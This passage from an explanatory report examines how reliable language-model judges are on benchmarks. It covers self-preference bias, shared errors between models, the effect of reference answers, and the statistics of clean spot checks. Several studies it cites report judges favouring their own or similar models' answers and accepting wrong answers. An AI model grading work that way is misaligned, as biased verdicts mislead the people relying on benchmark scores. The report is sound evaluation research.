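Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether judges do better if they reason first. Five models each judged with no reasoning, with a short chain of reasoning (roughly 100 to 240 word fragments on MATH500), and with a long one (about 800 to 1,500). The table gives harmful self-preference in per cent for these three conditions, in that order.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
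|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 → 23 → 15 | 48 → 41 → 40 | 65 → 21 → 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34 → 21 → 18 | 73 → 69 → 62 | 44 → 35 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 → 19 → 17 | 64 → 40 → 33 | 48 → 33 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60 → 27 → 24 | 68 → 63 → 53 | 54 → 42 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71 → 56 → 35 | 76 → 57 → 56 | 50 → 30 → 5 |

Harmful self-preference fell at every step. It fell least on MMLU, perhaps because reasoning helps a judge find a faulty calculation more than it helps with a fact the model hasn't learned.

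The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is more reliable than the comparison with long reasoning, because the same model judged the same answers. For long reasoning, Chen, Wei and colleagues switched to versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Those versions judged their own answers, so the judge and the answers changed along with the length of the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, the source of the 86% figure, was not part of this test.

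Reasoning models can also show this bias. In experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, one DeepSeek reasoning model scored 4.8 points on DBG, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. These differences are too small to rank the three with confidence.

### Newer ways to measure the bias

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they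 subtracted how often it picked an arbitrarily chosen answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

The results ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Both groups included capable judges, so general ability is a poor predictor of whether a judge favours its own answers.

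These numbers are less precise than they look, for two reasons. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Subtracting the baseline also removes general preferences for style or length only in part, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it removes them. The choice of answer in the baseline is arbitrary, so the baseline mostly reflects how consistently a model chooses, regardless of what it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself. It would still have an unfair advantage on a leaderboard, but the remedy would be to control for length rather than to hide who wrote the answer.

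They also tested a remedy in which the judge compares the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer judged better on most of the five wins. They report that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style from the experiment by having models select existing sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, and each model selected 20 for a story, 30 times. Each model's choices were still distinctive. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

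Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average rating. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae, Kim and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. The estimated self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

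With all ten judges included, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 0.181 points, so the result depends partly on leaving those two out. Letting the bias differ from judge to judge gave no significant average effect across all ten, but large differences between them. An average near zero could mean that some judges favour themselves and others do the opposite.

### Telling the judge whose answer it is

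In a second experiment, Chae, Kim and colleagues labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. For each judge, they used pairs of selections that it had rated about equally when it didn't know their source. Ratings were 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, and for six of them the "own" label raised the rating while the "other" label lowered it.

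The effect was weaker when the models rated research proposals on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1. Chae, Kim and colleagues did not test questions with a right answer, where a label might matter less.

A benchmark can easily remove explicit labels by sending the answer to the judge in a new request without the model's name. This matters most when a model reviews an answer in the same conversation where it wrote it, because the conversation identifies the author. Removing the label leaves other clues, such as style, and Chae, Kim and colleagues say it is still unclear whether hiding authorship reliably prevents the bias.

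### Does the bias change rankings?

Even a real bias may not change which model comes out ahead. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. They ranked between 10 and 27 models on each, first by accuracy and then by the choices of a judge that compared two answers at a time without seeing the correct one. To turn these choices into a ranking they used the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that the probability of i beating j,

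pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)),

fits the judge's choices as well as possible.

With the small model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two rankings differed in the order of only 6% to 9% of model pairs on four of the benchmarks, but 20% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. To correct for bias, Remeli and Hardt added terms to the formula to account for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family and for features of style such as length. They report that this changed the rankings only slightly.

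A bias towards one model family raises the scores of a few models, but changes their rank only if a competitor is close enough to overtake. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracies were at least one percentage point apart, which makes such changes less likely. They measured bias towards a family, and a judge's bias towards its own answers could be larger. Their result is good evidence that judge bias rarely reorders a whole ranking, but weaker evidence about two nearly equal models at the top, particularly if one of them is the judge.

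It also depends on comparing answers. When gpt-oss-20b instead marked each SimpleQA answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted, still without a reference answer, its marks put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order. A random ranking would average 50%.

### Marking one answer at a time

Many benchmark judges mark each answer on its own, but most research on self-preference has judges choose between two. The 86% figure has no direct equivalent when a judge marks answers separately, because it can accept or reject both and never has to prefer its own wrong answer to someone else's correct one. Chen, Wei and colleagues leave this kind of marking to future work.

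Self-preference would instead appear as error rates that differ depending on which model wrote the answer. A judge might accept every correct answer but reject only 60% of its own wrong answers, compared with 75% of other models' wrong answers. If a fifth of each model's answers are wrong, false acceptances would add eight percentage points to the judge's own score and five to every other model's, giving the judge an unfair advantage of three points.

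In three of the studies, judges rated answers one at a time, with mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising their own summaries when they had no second summary to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, while Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from all sources. *Play Favorites* found a small bias overall, but for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was larger on logical correctness, the quality closest to what a benchmark judge decides. Chae, Kim and colleagues found no bias on average in unlabelled ratings after making their corrections.

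All three used rating scales, which leave more room for taste than marking answers correct or incorrect against a reference. The direct test of whether a judge favours its own answers in correct-or-incorrect marking is to have people mark a sample of its answers and a sample of other models' answers, then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

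## Why does a model miss its own errors, and does a reference answer help?

A model can accept its own wrong answers without favouring its own work. If it has wrongly learned that the atmosphere of Venus is mostly nitrogen, it will answer "nitrogen" and then mark that answer correct. It would also accept "nitrogen" from any other model and reject "carbon dioxide", so hiding who wrote the answer doesn't help.

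This applies only to mistakes that the model would make again. Models generate text partly at random, so some wrong answers are slips that the model may catch on a second look. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) similarly splits a judge's error on an answer into its average over repeated runs and the fluctuation around that average. Running the judge more times reduces only the fluctuation, so a mistake that comes from a false belief remains.

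### Where the judge's mistakes fall

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 50 answers, or 5%. The effect on the score depends on which 50. In the first column below, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. In the second, most of them fall on questions the model also got wrong.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
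|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (of 900) | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 5 | 40 |
| Agreement with the true marks | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 95% | 60% |
| Published score (true score 90%) | 86% | 93% |

In terms of probabilities, the chance that the judge errs is 0.05 in both columns. The chance that it errs when the answer is wrong is

P(judge errs | answer wrong) = P(both err) / P(answer wrong),

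which is 0.005 / 0.10 = 5% for independent errors and 0.04 / 0.10 = 40% for correlated ones. The second figure could be as high as 50%, if all 50 mistakes fell on wrong answers. With a stronger model that gets only 50 questions wrong, a judge with the same 5% error rate could accept every wrong answer.

The phi coefficient (φ) measures how strongly two sets of errors are correlated. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the second column it is about 0.54. The two judges look the same in a spot check that reports only agreement, even though one lowers the score by four points and the other raises it by three.

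### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

To find out whether real judges behave like the second column, researchers need to know which questions the judge can answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected this information in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, each with a reference answer, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses.

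Human markers graded each response three times. They had the reference answer and could look things up, but not with a chatbot, and they marked a response wrong if it contained any mistake. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036. Five of the six models then judged these responses one at a time. Each judge could reason before giving its verdict, and its final verdict was the majority of five runs, which should remove many random errors.

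The experts also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and experts with no reference answer, one the judge wrote, and one a person wrote. The margins of error range from 0.05 to 0.14.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
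| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge reached a kappa of 0.2 on the questions it had got wrong. A human-written reference raised kappa on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. The "right" and "wrong" rows are not strictly comparable, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which probably differs between easy and hard questions. But the responses within a row are the same with and without a reference, so the mix can't explain the low values.

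When a judge writes its own reference answer, it takes an extra step but gains no new knowledge. In a second task, the judges had to pick the correct response in each of 604 pairs. A self-written reference helped all five judges on questions they could answer. On questions they couldn't answer, it left kappa unchanged or lowered it, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o's kappa on those questions reached 0.83.

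A model can write the reference, as long as somebody has checked it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers as references. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references and 0.46 for none. Kappa fell to 0.21 when the reference contained a deliberate mistake, so an unchecked reference can be worse than no reference. Mistakes also occur by accident, as they did in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions.

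*No Free Labels* also comes close to the test described at the end of the previous section, because it reports error rates separately for a judge's own answers and for other models' answers. On average, judges accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and a human-written reference narrowed it.

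Krumdick and colleagues interpret this gap as self-preference, but missing knowledge could also produce it, as with harmful self-preference in the previous section. A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include many to questions it can answer, where mistakes are easier to spot. Isolating favouritism would require comparing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

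### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, measured specificity on a larger scale. Fourteen models wrote comments to help students fix 366 faulty Python programs they had written for 69 assignments. The models then marked their own and each other's comments as valid or invalid. Experts marked the comments of six of the models. By the published counts, only 453 of these 5,973 comments (7.6%) were invalid.

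Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because so few comments were invalid, a judge with those two rates would still agree with the experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, at 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones. On the same mix of comments, it would agree with the experts about 82% of the time, so someone who chose a judge by agreement would reject the one that caught the most invalid comments.

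The judges also tended to miss the same comments. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen. If each judge missed 75% of them independently, all fourteen would miss a given comment only about 2% of the time. A majority vote therefore caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%, but Jain and colleagues needed the human marks to find that four was the best threshold.

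They got better results by estimating each judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human marks and correcting the scores to match. When they calibrated on five of the six expert-marked models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model it marks. Correlated errors would violate that assumption, especially when a model marks itself.

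The study doesn't show how much of the leniency comes from missing knowledge, because it didn't separate programs that a judge could repair from those it couldn't. The marking prompt may also have contributed to the leniency. It attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which could encourage trust, although it also included a warning that they might be invalid. The judges saw the test results and a corrected program, but they had no independent reference, because the same model had written both the correction and the comments.

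### What a reference answer changes

A good reference answer makes false acceptances much rarer because it turns the judge's task into a comparison. Feng and colleagues tested several judges on factual questions, and people marked 400 of the answers by looking up the facts. One judge saw a list of reference answers and marked each response as correct or incorrect. Its marks averaged 0.027 for wrong answers and 0.802 for right ones, a specificity of about 97% and a sensitivity of about 80%. GPT-4o was similarly strict with its own answers to the fire-safety questions.

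The remaining errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, a judge of this kind wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the reference list was incomplete, and a judge that relies on the list can't recognise correct answers missing from it.

Independent evidence can fill some of these gaps. The researchers looked at 26 answers that had been labelled wrong using the benchmark's references but that their own markers found correct. Judges with only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges with facts retrieved from outside sources scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

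Their own grader, FactForm, combines the two approaches. It accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer contains a serious false statement. Otherwise, it consults a short note that a model prepared from Wikipedia. The search for this note uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias it towards evidence that supports that answer. On the 400 answers, FactForm gave correct answers an average score of 0.918, compared with 0.802 from the correct-or-incorrect judge. However, it also gave wrong answers more credit, 0.073 compared with 0.027. These results suggest that retrieved facts mainly help the grader recognise correct answers that the references don't cover, and help less with catching wrong ones.

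### When the judge overrides the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing correct references with false ones. For each question, taken from four sets of factual questions, they prepared one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge marked both answers against each reference. A judge that follows its instructions accepts the answer that matches the reference it was given, even when that reference is false.

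Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible alternatives that GPT-5 had suggested. Accuracy dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ for six of the thirteen judges, first with the original reference and then with the replacement.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
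|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched a false reference, because the judges often rejected those answers.

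Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that neither larger models nor better prompts remove. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models were no more reliable. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. So the problem looks serious for many older or non-reasoning judges but small for at least one newer model.

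It's also unclear how often the problem affects a benchmark. In this experiment the judge was usually right and the reference wrong. Overriding a false reference can even produce the correct mark, as Krumdick and colleagues found with some of their deliberately faulty references. It is more worrying when a correct reference contradicts a judge's false belief.

In one part of the experiment, the researchers selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then replaced that reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy was almost the same with both references. The researchers conclude that judges are reliable when the reference agrees with their own answer. If so, the result also implies that judges followed the original reference about equally well, even though it contradicted their answer. This fits the large benefit of human-written references in *No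 Free Labels*.

The model's confidence in its own answer may explain the difference. A model often has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, whereas a random replacement contradicts an answer in which it has high confidence. If so, benchmarks are most at risk when there is good reason to doubt their references, as with invented facts or facts that changed after the judge's training. On FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% with random replacements.

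### Whether a different judge makes the same mistakes

A different model used as the judge can catch a wrong answer only if it doesn't share the mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

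Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from Writer even gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Comparing the models' shared errors with random guessing makes the models seem more alike than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the true answer also count as sharing an error. A tempting wrong answer is still a problem for a judge, whatever makes it tempting. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

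Kim and colleagues then worked out what such errors do to scores when a judge marks other models by its own answers. The error in a model's score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

A model's score rises when it makes the same mistakes as the judge and falls when it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong. In the paper's data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. The method would give the judge itself a score of 100%, since it always agrees with its own answers. This is an extreme case, because real judges can change their answers when shown a different one, but it shows how a ranking can be distorted without any favouritism.

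*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested judges' actual verdicts. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judges marked the free answers as correct or wrong without a reference answer. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The similarity measure works like kappa, but its chance agreement depends on the two models' accuracies, so two strong models don't count as similar just because both are usually right.

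Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51%, compared with 41%). Either shared mistakes or a bias toward answers in a familiar style would produce this pattern. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

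Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the k judges:

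n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges' errors were independent. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each consisted of judges from different companies, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%.

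Ambiguity explains some of these shared errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On a second task, where they picked the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0. Similarly, in the Colombian study, a vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

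In the example of 1,000 answers, a different judge with a 5% error rate would accept about 30 of the 100 wrong answers if its errors had a correlation of 0.39 with the answerer's. The self-judging model accepted 40, and a fully independent judge would accept 5. This is only a rough illustration, because the 0.39 comes from judges on another task.

Other work suggests that judges can differ more than this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, check research reports and coding work against rubrics. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research and 20.6% for coding. These figures don't show that the errors were independent. If overlap means the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two independent judges would overlap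 by about 8% if each had an error rate of 15%, and by about 18% if each had an error rate of 30%.

In that study, judges often accepted partial evidence as enough or added requirements that the rubric didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was especially strict on coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as required. Judges from different companies can differ in how strictly they read a rubric, so changing the judge may help more with these mistakes than with a fact that all the models get wrong.

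## What does a spot check that finds no errors prove?

Goloburda and colleagues reported 100% agreement between their human annotator and GPT-5 on ambiguous questions. Perfect agreement does not prove that the judge makes no mistakes, because a small sample can easily miss mistakes elsewhere in the benchmark. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, because the observed error rate is 0 out of n. Medical researchers face it when a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone, and their mathematics applies equally well to judges.

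### How often a sample misses the errors

Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share e of the answers. A verdict picked at random is then right with probability 1 − e. If people check n verdicts and the checks are independent, they find no errors with probability

P(no errors found) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

In the example of 1,000 answers from the first section, the judge wrongly accepted 20, so e is 0.02. A check of 50 answers finds no errors with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and a check of 100 finds none about 13% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires checking 149 answers. The formula slightly understates the chance of finding an error because it allows the same answer to be checked twice. If no answer is checked twice, the probabilities of finding no errors fall to 35% and 12%, and checking 138 answers is enough for a 95% chance of finding one.

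The same formula shows which error rates a clean check makes implausible. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for e gives

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the judge's error rate were higher than this value, the chance of finding no errors in the spot check would be below 5%. The value is therefore the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) shows this for side effects in small medical trials.

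There is a shortcut. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in a 1983 article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Answers checked, no errors found | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance that a judge with 2% errors gets this result |
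|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 67% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 13% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | practically zero |

The last two rows assume a benchmark with many more than 1,000 answers.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published reports of keyhole surgery. None of the reports mentioned a patient who had lost a limb or died because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the reports.

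The usual formula for a margin of error fails when a spot check finds no errors. It uses the standard error √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed agreement and n is the number of answers checked, and this is zero when a is 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bootstrapping, which resamples the checked answers, also fails because a sample without errors can only produce more samples without errors. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead.

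Statistical software may report a higher bound than the table does because it usually calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the observed rate is zero, the true rate can't be lower, so the reported "95%" interval really gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 50 clean checks, the interval's upper end is 7.1%, compared with 5.8% in the table.

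If the check does find errors, a more general version of the bound applies, which is the error rate at which a sample would contain the observed number of errors or fewer only 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this version for the error rate of a language-model judge. Finding one error in 50 checks instead of none raises the upper bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

### What a clean check rules out

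A spot check that finds no errors is good evidence against large, common faults. For example, the program that extracts verdicts might misread the verdict on one answer in ten. Or the marking prompt might make the judge reject every answer above a certain length, when a tenth of the correct answers are that long. A check of 50 random answers would miss a fault affecting 10% of the answers only about one time in 200. Faults like these could ruin a benchmark, so even a small check is worth doing.

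A check of 100 answers that finds no errors also supports the more specific claim that the judge gives the wrong verdict on at most about 3% of the answers. That may be accurate enough to compare a model that scores 60% with one that scores 80%, but it is less reassuring when two models are one percentage point apart.

### Why the bound says little about wrong answers

A spot check can catch the judge accepting a wrong answer only if the sample contains wrong answers. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 contains an average of 2.5 wrong answers.

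The same bound works for a subgroup such as the wrong answers, with n replaced by the number of wrong answers in the sample. If there are three and the judge rejected them all, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. If there are two, it is 78%. So a judge that made no errors on 50 answers might still accept more than half of all wrong answers if only two or three of the 50 were wrong.

| Random answers checked, no errors found | Wrong answers among them, on average | Upper bound on false acceptance |
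|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 2 or 3 | 78% or 63% |
| 100 | 5 | 45% |
| 300 | 15 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.8% |

The judge in the example accepts 40% of wrong answers. If the sample contains three wrong answers, the judge rejects all three with probability 0.6³, or 22%. Even a judge that accepts every answer unread passes if the sample contains no wrong answers. When 5% of answers are wrong, 36% of samples of 20 and 8% of samples of 50 contain none.

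The result for ambiguous questions at the start of this section has the same weakness. If the 150 or 250 verdicts the annotator checked were a random sample, the upper bound on the overall error rate is 2.0% or 1.2%, respectively. But the sample probably included only one or two requests for clarification. Even if GPT-5 recognised every request in the sample, it could still miss up to 95% of all such requests if the sample contained one, or 78% if it contained two.

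*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports on a panel of language models that looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other should not. Human judges found 5.5% of the pairs faulty, but the panel flagged only 1.7%. The panel's decisions were about 95% accurate overall, yet it found only about 11% of the faulty pairs. At that overall accuracy, a random check of 20 decisions would find no errors about 35% of the time.

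A spot check that finds no grading errors proves less as models improve. If a model gets 99% of the questions right, 100 random checks contain one wrong answer on average, so a clean result leaves the false acceptance rate almost completely unknown.

### Checking more of the wrong answers

A spot check that finds no errors is stronger evidence when it includes more wrong answers. If the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers, checking six of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false acceptance. If a check of 29 wrong answers finds no false acceptances, the 95% upper confidence bound on the judge's false acceptance rate falls below 10%. When 5% of all answers are wrong, finding 29 wrong ones by random sampling would take about 580 checks.

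Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and the judge's verdicts help only a little. In the example, all 30 answers that the judge rejected are wrong, so checking them finds wrong answers quickly but none of the judge's mistakes. Its 20 false acceptances are among the 970 answers it accepted. If people check only accepted answers, they need 144 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false acceptance, only five fewer than with random sampling from all 1,000.

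Even if a spot check of accepted answers finds no errors, the judge may also have accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than the check suggests. If people check 100 of the 970 accepted answers and find no errors, up to 3.0% of the 970, or about 29 answers, could still be wrong. Together with the 30 rejected answers, that would make 59 wrong answers, and the judge would have accepted almost half of them.

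Finding an error takes fewer checks if people have evidence besides the judge's verdict of which answers are likely wrong. Suppose a second model disagrees with the judge on 100 of the accepted answers, including 12 of the 20 false acceptances. Checking 24 of those 100 at random then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false acceptance. But those checks can't set an upper limit on errors among the other 870 accepted answers, so people still need to check some of those.

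Anyone who samples unevenly also has to weight the results. If people check one in four answers from the suspicious group and one in twenty from the rest, each error counts as four in the first group and twenty in the second. Without these weights, the agreement figure describes only the sample, as with the AIRBench sample in an earlier section.

Another way to get more wrong answers is to have the judge mark a weaker model's answers. However, a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to spot. This matters especially in self-judging, because the judge may be least reliable on the mistakes it makes itself.

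Researchers can also create wrong answers on purpose. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes how researchers planted faults in the work of AI agents on clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The 91% therefore depends on the mix of faults the researchers planted, which may differ from the mix that occurs naturally.

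### How much a clean check should change expectations

The upper bound describes a worst case, not an estimate of the error rate or the probability that the true rate is below the bound. Both require an assumption, made before the check, about how reliable the judge is likely to be. Bayesian statisticians express this assumption as a prior distribution.

Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a new blood test for a rare genetic disorder. It had screened 13,000 newborns without a positive result when it came back positive for Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three. About 1 in 250,000 babies had the disorder, so the chance that Casey was ill depended almost entirely on the test's false positive rate. She was certainly ill if that rate was zero, as observed, but her chance of being ill was only 1.7% if the rate was at its upper bound of 3/13,000.

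After talking to the test's developers, Smith and colleagues assumed that the false-positive rate had been about 1 in 1,000 before the screening results came in. They described their uncertainty with a beta distribution, which amounts to having already seen a errors in a + b trials. After n more trials without an error, the expected error rate is

expected error = a / (a + b + n).

With a = 1 and b = 999, the 13,000 clean results reduced the estimated false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 14,000. That put Casey's chance of being ill at 5.3%. Further tests showed that she was healthy and that her result was the test's first false positive. The clean record had practically ruled out false positive rates above 1 in 1,000, but it was compatible with much smaller ones.

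The same formula applies to a judge. Suppose someone expects a judge to be wrong on 5% of answers, as confidently as if they had seen one error in 20 checks. After 50 more checks with no errors, they should expect an error rate of 1/70, or 1.4%. If they had started out as confident as someone who had seen five errors in 100 checks, the same 50 checks would lower their estimate only to 5/150, or 3.3%.

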